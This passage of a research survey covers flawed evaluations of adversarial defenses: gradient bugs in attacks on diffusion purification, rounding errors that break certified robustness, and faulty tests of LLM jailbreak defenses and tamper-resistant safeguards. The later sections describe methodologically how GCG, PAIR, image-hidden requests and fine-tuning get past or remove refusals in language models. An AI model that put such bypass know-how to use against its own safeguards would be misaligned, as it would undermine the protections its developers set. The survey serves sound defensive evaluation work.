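A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the whole purification process, which requires working backward through 100 passes of a large network. Storing the intermediate results takes more memory than a graphics processor has. DiffPure used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backward in time. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, pointed out that the quality of this estimate depends on the numerical solver. They proposed computing the gradient with fewer, larger steps, then testing the finished image on the full process. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed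 AutoAttack's failures against purification to memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

Checkpointing can compute the exact gradient. It saves only the image at each step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass, which takes extra time but little memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used it and found DiffPure and GDMP weaker than their creators had claimed. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the existing evaluations of DiffPure insufficient.

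### Errors in the purifier's gradient

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) reports problems in all of the earlier checkpointing code and provides a replacement called DiffGrad. Most of the faults arise because the backward pass does not exactly reproduce the forward pass.

One fault is that the network can receive slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. A widely used library for such processes stores the current time as a 32-bit number, while the checkpointing code may store it as a 64-bit one. In 32 bits, for example, 0.1 becomes about 0.1000000015, and repeated subtraction widens the difference. On one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient error was over 90% of the correct gradient's size at t* = 0.03 and reached 100% at DiffPure's usual setting of 0.1.

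They describe a gradient with 100% error as nearly at right angles to the correct one. The error alone does not establish that, since a computed gradient of zero would also have 100% error. In both cases, the gradient gives the attack little useful direction.

Guidance causes a worse error. GDMP guides each step with the gradient of a distance between the current image and the original, so the input affects the result at every step as well as at the start. To compute the full gradient, an attacker has to differentiate this guidance gradient, and standard software does not keep the information needed for that unless the programmer asks for it. At GDMP's usual setting, leaving the guidance out of the gradient computation produced a relative error above 10,000 on the test image, which is possible only if the missing part of the gradient nearly cancels the rest.

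The backward pass also has to reuse the random noise from the forward pass. In DiffPure the noise drops out of the gradient, so a mismatch does little harm, but guidance can depend on the noise. Even without random numbers, a graphics library may use a different method for the same calculation in the backward pass. Kassis and colleagues measured the resulting error at less than 0.01% and removed it by making the library use the same method in both passes.

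Earlier evaluations also used too few runs. Because the defense is random, an attacker averages the gradient over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. These evaluations typically used 10 to 20 runs, but in DiffBreak's test the gradient kept getting steadier until about 64.

The code for DiffHammer, an attack designed for purification, used Lee and Kim's larger steps to compute the gradient but applied them to images saved from a forward pass with smaller steps. The gradient therefore didn't match any process that was actually run, and the error was about as large as the gradient itself. In the DiffHammer study, an attack with supposedly exact gradients left DiffPure with 36.91% accuracy, whereas BPDA, a much cruder method, left it with 32.81% in DiffBreak's comparison. An attack with exact gradients should not be weaker than BPDA, so the higher accuracy was a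 warning sign.

To check DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues compared every image it recomputed during the backward pass with the one saved during the forward pass, and the images matched exactly. They also repeated the earlier tests. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with each finished adversarial image purified and classified once.

| Source of the gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
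|---|---|---|
| Attack that ignores the defense | not reported | 90.06% |
| BPDA | not reported | 75.59% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | not reported |
| Earlier checkpointing (the 2024 study) | 62.11% | not reported |
| Larger steps (Lee and Kim) | 48.28% | 24.53% |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | not reported |
| DiffGrad, 10 attack steps | 48.05% | 19.53% |

For DiffPure, the corrected gradient did no better than the 2023 approximation or DiffAttack. DiffBreak uses 256 test images, which gives a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the three results are indistinguishable. The exact gradient had done 14 points worse when its code was faulty, so in this case a careful approximation was more reliable than a buggy exact gradient.

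DiffGrad's advantage is clearer when the finished adversarial image goes through the defense 20 times and a single error counts as a successful attack. Under this rule, the 2024 study reported robust accuracy of 56.25% for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP. DiffGrad lowered these figures to 30.86% and 10.55%.

### One random run or many

A random defense may classify the same adversarial image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The measured robust accuracy therefore depends on how many runs the tester makes and how the runs count. Suppose a single run misclassifies an attacked image with probability q. The table shows how often the image would count as robust under different rules:

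| Probability of error, q | One run | All of 11 runs must be correct | Majority of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 2% | 92% |
| 60% | 40% | less than 0.1% | 25% |

A tester who uses one run may report 70% robustness on images that an attacker could almost always get through by submitting each one 11 times. Kassis and colleagues give phishing and spam filters as examples where nothing stops an attacker from trying again. They call the single-run score statistically invalid, which seems too strong. Averaged over many images, it fairly estimates robustness against an attacker who has one attempt, though it overstates robustness against one who has more.

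The strict rule has the opposite weakness of understating robustness, according to presentation slides by Kassis and colleagues. The program in *DiffBreak* applies this rule at every step of the attack and stops at the first error. With 100 steps and ten runs per step, an image may go through up to 1,000 random draws, so unlucky errors like ME-Net's have many chances to occur.

Kassis and colleagues therefore propose that the defense itself should purify each input several times and return the most common answer. They attacked a larger CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack and the corrected gradients, and varied the number of runs:

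| Runs per image | DiffPure, one error counts | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, one error counts | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

Majority voting gives the defense some real protection, since accuracy rises with the number of votes even though the attack with 128 runs had a steadier gradient. Purifying an image 128 times takes about 27 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about 5 seconds for a single run. DiffPure's 17.58% in the last row differs from the 17.19% above it by one image out of 256.

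The largest change was for MimicDiffusion, a newer defense that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Code that ignores the guidance gradient leaves an attacker with no gradient to follow. The original paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when one misclassification in 128 runs counted as a successful attack, and 25.78% under a majority vote. The majority-vote figure is the better comparison with the original claim because it doesn't reward the attacker for lucky draws, and it is still 67 points lower.

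Kassis and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP under majority voting to between 0% and about 3%, using a new attack that makes smooth changes over groups of neighboring pixels. The attack limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure, not how much each pixel changes, so these results are weak evidence about the accuracy originally claimed at 8/255. The tests with corrected gradients and the original budget are more relevant to that claim, and in those DiffPure kept between 39% and 48% accuracy under majority voting.

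## Can rounding errors undo a proof of robustness?

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified defenses try to prove, for each image, that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. The share of images with both a correct answer and a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and no attack should be able to push accuracy below it. But the proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round almost every result, and the same rounding that erases softmax gradients can make a proof false.

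### Verifiers and randomized smoothing

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a perturbation budget and tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which introduced the verifier MIPVerify, distinguishes complete verifiers from incomplete ones. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the image safe or produces an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier is faster because it overestimates how much the network's outputs can change, but this means it sometimes fails to prove that a safe image is safe.

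Randomized smoothing doesn't require any analysis of the network. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius r is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%. The theorem works because noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the votes on one image limit how the votes on the other can turn out. Testers typically estimate p from 100,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong.

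### A certified radius that is too large

Rounding can cause a false certificate even for a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and uses the sign of the result as its answer. The distance from an input x to the decision boundary is

$$R = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant decimal digits. Let w be (1, 1), b be 0, and both input values be 1. The output is 2, and the true distance to the boundary is 2/√2, or about 1.414. The computer stores √2 as 1.41, divides 2 by it to get 1.418, and rounds that to 1.42.

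An attacker lowers both input values to −0.001. The output becomes −0.002, so the answer changes. Each value has moved by 1.001, for a total distance of about 1.416. The altered input is therefore an adversarial example inside the certified radius of 1.42.

Real computers keep many more digits, so the gap is far smaller. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched it for adversarial examples by moving straight toward the boundary, stopping at the certified radius, and trying many neighboring floating-point values. They found them for about half of the randomly generated linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs. This is roughly the expected rate, because rounding makes the radius too large about as often as too small.

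The program that measures the size of the attacker's change also rounds. When Jin and colleagues counted only changes that were within the certified radius even after allowing for this rounding, the success rate dropped to about 5%. On classifiers trained to separate two MNIST digits, the highest success rate dropped from 23.24% to 0.16%, or about three images in 2,000. In one of their examples, with pixels on a 0-to-255 scale, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the measured distance between the original and adversarial images was 333.6087764918924.

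Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius would not be a sound fix, because the error grows with the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed a case in which the error reached about 1,000. The inputs were in the billions and the radius works out to more than 10¹⁶, so the relative error was tiny.

### Attacks on verified networks

A complete verifier has no safety margin, so a rounding error anywhere in the calculation can change its answer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify on networks they had trained to resist PGD. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, found the point within the perturbation budget where the network came closest to a wrong answer, and then made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until the network's answer changed.

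They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementations differed only in how they computed convolutions (the sums over small patches of the image). The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds more, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes. A proof about the network can therefore hold for one graphics library setting and fail for another.

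Dimming the images was essential to this attack. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because it overestimates how much a perturbation can change the network's output, and the dimmed images' margins were too small to allow for that error.

Jin and colleagues attacked unmodified test images instead. They moved each image toward the boundary in tiny steps until the network's answer changed, then used a verifier to check whether the image was safe at exactly that distance. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, a verifier of the same type as MIPVerify wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.83%. The incomplete verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 2.6% on a much simpler network. These rates are high because the attack always tests the borderline distance. A tester who fixes the budget in advance would rarely choose one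 so close to it.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how far such violations extend in networks that nobody had tampered with. The certifier he tested computes how fast the gap between two logits can change as the input moves. It certifies an image if the gap is larger than that rate times the budget. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its programmers had formally proved its code correct, but the network still ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

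Murray found false certificates for all three networks, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test image when the image and its perturbed version both had ordinary 8-bit pixel values. When the networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates at radii between 0.0004 and 0.009, much closer to the radii that people test.

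### Networks built to exploit rounding

Rounding matters far more if the attacker also supplies the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, with ω = 10¹⁷. Near that size, consecutive 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16 apart, so 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁷. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The software behind MIPVerify may add the numbers in another order, get 0, and then treat the neuron as always off.

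Zombori and colleagues used this neuron as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. When the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can always brighten it enough. The correct adversarial error, the share of images that the attacker can make the network misclassify, was therefore 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the switch.

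A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, the weights only have to average about 2 for their product to be large enough. As a defense, they changed every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, and either the switch stops working or the verifier can detect it. In one network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify now found an adversarial example for 98.3% of the test images. They offer this defense only against their own attack and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

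Murray's version of the attack needs no hidden switch. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes nothing important. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a value of 0.4 becomes 1,000,000.375, and rounding in the output layer loses more precision. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still verified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust at a radius of 0.3.

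At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued. Unlike the earlier violations, these affected ordinary 8-bit test images at standard budgets. This is a concern for an agency that approves networks from outside companies, though researchers who certify their own networks have little reason to worry about it.

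### False certificates from smoothing

Rounding can break randomized smoothing in a different way, by leaving a trace of the original image in the noisy one. Suppose again that a computer keeps three significant digits, and that a pixel has the value 0.824. Adding noise of −0.812 gives 0.012. Three-digit noise values near −0.812 are 0.001 apart, so none of them could give 0.0123. But if the original pixel were 0, noise of 0.0123 would give exactly that value.

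A classifier can detect the difference by subtracting 0.824 from the noisy value and then adding 0.824 back. This returns 0.012 unchanged. For 0.0123, the subtraction gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812, and adding 0.824 gives 0.012 instead of 0.0123.

In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) turned this test into a one-line classifier for a single pixel. With σ = 0.5, the classifier returned class 1 for every noisy copy of a pixel at 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of a black pixel. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the black pixel is only 0.82 away and gets the other class.

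The effect is much stronger for whole images, since a classifier can run the test on thousands of pixels at once. Voráček and Hein built a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier with 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test images at a radius of 3, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier contains the test images, so this failure can't happen by accident. For ordinary smoothed networks, they found no substantial difference between the usual certificates and ones that account for rounding.

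Jin and colleagues reported that their search also broke up to 21.11% of smoothing certificates on an MNIST network without any such construction. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and gave a likely reason. The attack tried many candidate images and accepted a simple majority of noisy votes as proof of a wrong answer, so some successes may have been luck, as with ME-Net. Jin's own figures support this explanation. At the highest noise level, the success rate fell from 21.11% to 4.79% when the number of noisy copies rose from 100 to 10,000, a change that would reduce sampling error but not rounding error.

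### What sound arithmetic costs

The standard fix is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and reports the lower limit of the radius. In the three-digit example, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42. Dividing 2 by 1.42 and rounding down gives a radius of 1.40, which is safe and only 1% too small. Jin and colleagues applied this method to their random linear classifiers, and their attack's success rate fell to zero.

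The intervals can widen at every layer of a deep network until the verifier proves almost nothing. Murray compared his repaired certifier with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that accounts for rounding in networks of that size. In 32-bit arithmetic, the GPU version of ERAN certified almost no images on four of five networks.

Murray instead calculates a separate limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs and requires the gap between logits to cover that movement as well. His certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found and took only milliseconds per image. It lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors beforehand recovered most of the loss. So far it handles only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU.

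Integer arithmetic avoids the problem. Jia and Rinard point out that if every activation is a multiple of one fixed number and every weight is a multiple of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of those two numbers. Rounding a computed sum to the nearest such multiple then removes any error smaller than half that product. The defender has to train a network that works under this restriction, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers had studied such training much less than ordinary robust training.

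For smoothing, Voráček and Hein draw the noisy pixel values as whole brightness steps, using random integers and thresholds computed in advance to high precision. The noisy image then lacks the low-order digits that revealed the original, and the certified radius in the one-pixel example shrinks to 0.6, below 0.82. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.82 seconds with the unsound version, 9.87 seconds with theirs when they reused the same noise for every image, and 31.7 seconds when they drew new noise each time. With σ = 0.25, their version certified 60.0% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the unsound one. Since the sound version can run almost as fast and certifies almost as many images, there is little reason to keep using the unsound one on images.

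### Verifiers in use in 2025 and 2026

Most leading verifiers have not clearly adopted these repairs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the seven teams' descriptions of their own tools. Only the developers of PyRAT, which finished third, say that their tool maintains floating-point soundness. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a successor to the verifiers that Jia and Rinard, and Jin and colleagues, attacked. Its developers say that it runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic but don't mention rounding errors. The descriptions are short, so a tool may have protections that its developers left out.

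The competition does penalize wrong answers, deducting 150 points for each one and awarding 10 for each correct one. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organizers run the counterexample through the network in standard software, so actual floating-point behavior settles the dispute. But a false proof goes unpenalized if no other tool finds a counterexample and the organizers don't know the answer in advance. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's test sets, helps by using only networks with a planted counterexample that PGD has trouble finding. Any proof of safety on it indicates a bug, though the test set is meant to catch faulty verifiers in general, not rounding errors specifically.

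A verifier could also examine the code that runs the network, including its number formats, instead of an idealized model. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports mixed results from earlier attempts to do this with general-purpose software verifiers, which do not scale well to large networks and gave many wrong answers in some settings.

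## Do defenses for language models suffer from the same mistakes?

Someone attacking a large language model wants a forbidden answer instead of a wrong label. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer anyway. A jailbreak defense is meant to block such prompts through further training or a filter around the model.

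To test a defense, researchers take a list of harmful requests, use an attack to rewrite each one, and send the results to the defended model. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer harmful or safe. The attack success rate is the share of requests that lead to a harmful answer. Papers also report a "defense success rate", but its definition varies. In *TERM* (2026), a recent defense, it is the share of attack prompts that fail. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, it is how much the defense reduces the attacks' success, so a useless defense scores 0. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time without a defense and 20% with it, the defense scores 80% by TERM's definition and 50% by the survey's, assuming the survey's definition refers to the relative reduction.

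Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to stop a different attacker, one who fine-tunes an open-weight model (trains it further on new data). Anyone can download such a model, and fine-tuning normally removes its refusals within a few steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claimed that their method, TAR, withstands "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. They scored it on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing gives 25%. *Representation Noising* (2024), by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, describes RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material toward random noise. Its test uses a classifier to rate how harmful the model's answers are after fine-tuning. In both tests a low score counts as a success for the defense, so a bug that makes fine-tuning fail also makes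 the defense look successful.

### Prompts in the wrong format

Before a chat model reads a message, a program wraps it in a chat template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Testing a model without its usual template is much like giving a classifier images with the wrong normalization.

TAR's original test used plain questions without a template and took the answer letter that the model rated most probable as its next token. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.) Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the biology part of the test in four formats, with no fine-tuning:

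| Prompt format | Undefended model | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With a start-of-text marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| With the chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| With both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

One marker raised the first release's accuracy from the level of guessing to almost 40%. In the chat format the model often answered in sentences, which the next-token method can't score properly. When GPT-4o or human graders read the whole answers, accuracy was above 45%, so the model had kept much of the knowledge it was meant to lose. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in October 2024 that the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities had been contaminated. The accuracy of their second release stayed near 25% in every format.

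The template also affects how well an attack works. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 requests. GCG uses gradients to find a string that, added to a request, makes the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. It succeeded on 77% of requests with the developer's recommended template and on 85% with the default template in a popular software library. The success rate was 71% when the model's weights were stored in 8 bits and 47% when the system message (the developer's standing instructions) was left out. With 100 requests, chance may explain part of the smaller gaps, but not the 30-point drop without a system message.

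Omitting a single token can distort an evaluation as much. Llama 2 begins each answer with a white-space token, which the standard software doesn't add to the attack's target phrase. Without it, GCG has to push the model toward an opening that it almost never produces. After 250 steps, the attack succeeded on 91% of requests with the token and 63% without it, so the omission alone made the model look more robust.

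### Text that turns into different tokens

GCG searches over tokens, but users of a hosted model can send only text. If the attack finds that the tokens "note" and "book" work well side by side, converting them to text and back may merge them into the single token "notebook", in which case the model never receives that pair. Images have the same problem when a file format rounds off fractional pixel values.

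Attack programs usually check for impossible token sequences by converting the attack string's tokens to text and back, separately from the rest of the conversation. This misses tokens that merge where the string meets the request or the template. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a testing toolbox whose corresponding author is also Beyer, checks the entire conversation instead. Over 3,000 GCG runs, it rejected 56.4% of candidate strings, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack. The average difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some, up to 15% of the strings that had passed the older check were impossible.

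The error can make a defense look weaker or stronger than it is. A tester who feeds tokens straight to the model counts successes that no user could reproduce, which makes the defense look weaker. Sending text instead makes it look stronger, because part of the attack's search went to token sequences that change when converted to text and back. *AdversariaLLM* reports up to 28% higher attack success after correcting this and related faults, including white-space errors. The example is again GCG on Llama 2, so the gain is probably largely the white-space effect that Beyer and colleagues measured, not separate evidence.

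Processing several prompts at once causes another mismatch. The program pads the shorter prompts to a common length. With a standard library function, the model's answers to the batch then differ from its answers to the same prompts run one at a time, by far more than rounding can explain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two answers matched for only 7.5 tokens on average. For R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, they matched for 0.45 tokens, so they usually differed from the first token. The toolbox's own function raised these averages to 53 and 110 tokens, but it did slightly worse than the standard function on Phi-3. As with batch normalization, a tester can check for this fault by running one prompt alone and then in a batch.

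### Answers cut short

Testers often stop the model after a fixed number of tokens to save computing time. If a model writes 300 tokens of warnings and background before the harmful part, a test that stops at 256 tokens records a safe answer. A defense that only made the model wordier would then seem to work. Stopping early can also make a model look less safe than it is, because models sometimes begin to comply and then refuse, and a short excerpt shows only the compliance.

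Beyer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that answer length affects attack success and say the field has no standard for it. Some testers limit how much the model writes, and others limit how much the judge reads. They recommend letting the model finish its answer, though in their own comparison of judges they cut answers off at 256 tokens for at least one attack.

Testers also tend to collect only one answer per prompt, generated by picking the most probable token at each step. Deployed chatbots choose among probable tokens at random, so a model that looks safe in this test may still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time. Similarly, a randomized image defense can pass one run and fail the next.

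### Judges that mislabel answers

Whether a text is harmful is a matter of judgment, unlike whether an image classifier's answer is right. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5,269,564 answers, produced by ten attacks on 25 models. One judge was stricter throughout, as its definition of a successful jailbreak implies. Replacing the judge could change which defense looks best, because the gap between the two judges varied by up to 25% between attacks and 24% between models. These answers had no human labels, so the comparison doesn't show which judge is more often wrong.

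Beyer and colleagues did have human labels for a smaller case, a 2024 study that compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to the automated judge, o1 handled 87.5% safely and Claude 78.9%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, which is no clear difference (p ≈ 0.38). The judge scored both models lower than the reviewers did, Claude by 11 points and o1 by 4.5. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated scores from a published chart, and they say the study's main conclusion still holds because it also rests on larger internal tests.

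*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that wording can also sway a judge. It tested 11 language models as judges of which of two sources was safer, and apologetic phrasing alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models weren't consistently better, and using a jury of several models reduced the problem without removing it. The effect may be smaller when a judge simply labels a response harmful or safe instead of comparing two sources. But many defenses train models to apologize when they refuse, so a judge that reacts to the apology could rate a defense as safer because of its tone.

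Judges that wrongly label safe answers as harmful inflate the results of attacks that try many prompts, as unlucky draws did with ME-Net. If a judge makes this error independently on 1% of safe answers, an attack that makes 250 useless attempts per request will still appear to succeed on 92% of requests. The GCG figures above come from this kind of test, so they may be too high, although comparisons between setups should be less affected. Beyer and colleagues recommend that people read a sample of answers, for example 100, for each new attack or defense.

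### Small and lopsided prompt sets

Harmful-request sets usually hold 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them, so the sampling error is large. Beyer and colleagues concede that small sets are adequate when the effect is large, and that text attacks take too much compute to run on thousands of prompts.

A set of prompts can also be smaller than it looks. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) studies an attack that tries many variations of each request and succeeds if any of them works. While preparing a larger run, the researchers counted the distinct prompts that one part of their program had sent. For each of 100 requests, the 100 supposed variations were identical, because a later step converted each request with a fixed template.

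Many sets also include a target phrase for each request, and almost all of these phrases open with the same few agreeable words. Defenses often train on similar data. Beyer and colleagues found that several safety-trained models resisted such an opening extremely strongly even when the request was harmless. An attack that aims for that opening will fail on these models even if they would give the harmful content in other words. R2D2, for instance, resists GCG fairly well but remains vulnerable to PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request.

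Averages over attacks are as misleading for language models as they were in DEEPSEC's ranking of image defenses. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same program and judge. On average, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but six never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. *TERM* still uses an unweighted mean over seven attacks as its main defense score.

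### Two tamper-resistant safeguards, tested again

Qi and colleagues reran the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the released models, starting with the defenders' own code.

RepNoise's code fed the fine-tuning data to the model in a fixed order and always chose the most probable token, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the shuffling). The published scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates (the size of each training step), the most successful of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one, and an attacker can run the attack more than once.

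They also found faults in the code. The attack's loss included the padding, so part of the training taught the model to predict filler. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack, which could have helped either side. With a standard training program and a loss computed only on the answers, fine-tuning made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The result was the same on new data without overlap, which included 699 test questions.

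TAR's programmers had tried to shuffle the data, but a library call could restore a fixed order or override the seed without warning. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data beforehand and reran three of the original attacks five times each. Two had originally recovered no biology knowledge, and the other had reached about 45% accuracy. With the data shuffled beforehand, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's 71%.

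The results varied so much because fine-tuning a TAR model produced enormous gradients in the first few steps, which sometimes ruined the model before it could learn anything. Starting training more gradually avoided this with almost no extra computation and reliably recovered most of the accuracy. This resembles gradient masking, because the defense disrupted the usual search without removing what the attacker was looking for. Training on data with no weapons content also restored the score, which is hard to explain if the model had lost the knowledge.

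The original test also understated how much the defense hurt the model's general abilities. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Tamirisa and colleagues used, the second TAR model's score fell from 65.7% to 55.0%. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school math problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming tasks, often because it wrote nonsense.

Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim in the final version of their paper (2025), in which they thank several of the critics. They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands, repeat each attack with three seeds, and concede that some kinds of fine-tuning still succeed. Their main table still averages over attacks and gives 35.2% for biology, but six of the 26 attacks exceed 50% and the best reaches 68%. The chemistry and cybersecurity versions held up better, with the best attack on each about 10 points below the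 undefended model. Qi and colleagues couldn't check those versions because only the biology model was public.

Rosati and colleagues had already acknowledged that high learning rates defeat RepNoise, and Rosati gave feedback on the re-evaluation. Later, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) raised attack success on such defenses from under 10% to between 16% and 97% with simple methods that compute no gradients.

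### A code audit that found no inflated result

Qi and colleagues found code faults in defenses from 2024. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) looked for a different fault in newer code. Some jailbreaks hide a harmful request in a picture and send it with harmless-looking text. A filter that examines the prompt should receive only what the attacker sends. But the most widely used benchmark of this kind stores the original request in plain words beside the attacker's text, without labeling which is which. If a test program passes the wrong field to the filter, the filter receives the plainly worded request, which is easier to detect and would never reach it in real use.

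The researchers read the code of four more test programs to see which field each one used. One built records that included the plain request but never read that field, another belonged to a defense that examines the model's output instead of the prompt, and a detector kept the two fields separate. They concluded that the mistake is easy to make, but they found no published number that it had inflated.

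### Checks that carry over from images

The gray-image argument does not apply to text, because a jailbreak may rewrite the entire prompt. Testers can limit the attacker's effort instead, and *AdversariaLLM* records queries, time and arithmetic operations for this purpose. Comparisons mean little without such limits, because attacks require very different amounts of work. At its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the model per request, while PAIR needs at most 60 answers from the model under attack. For fine-tuning, the number of training steps is a more natural limit. Qi and colleagues compare such limits to safe ratings, which certify that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

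The rule that an attack can't leave the attacker worse off than doing nothing also applies to language models. A jailbreaker can send the plain request, and someone who fine-tunes a model can go back to the original. TAR's chemistry model scored 28.4% before the attacks and an average of 27.1% after them. With about 400 questions, that difference could be chance, but it means the typical attack didn't help the attacker. A tester should keep the best result from the whole run, including the start. *TamperTest* (2026) takes a step in this direction by monitoring the model throughout fine-tuning.

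Checking whether results change with a defense's settings is useful for text too. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a defense that erases parts of a prompt before checking it, and 13.16% of attacks got through whether it erased about 40, 118 or 198 tokens. The defense's main setting evidently had no effect on these attacks, which disguise a request's meaning. Another defense, SmoothLLM, makes random character changes to prompts. Attacks on the model Phi-4 succeeded 38 times in 100 with SmoothLLM and 24 times in 100 without it. This was the only significant change among several models, so the test needs repeating before concluding that the defense does harm.

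On multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, anyone can confirm a successful attack, as with image classifiers. With free-form answers, claims that a defense works and claims that it has been broken both depend on the same fallible judge, so someone has to read the answers in both cases.

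## Can the attack itself be tested?

People found most of the faults described so far by reading the code, which takes time and may not be possible if a paper's code is unavailable. But an attack is a program, so it can also be tested the way programmers routinely test programs, by running it on cases where the right answer is already known.

### Checks on a paper's numbers

In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues describe several results that any working attack should produce. A reader can check for many of them in a paper's tables and plots.

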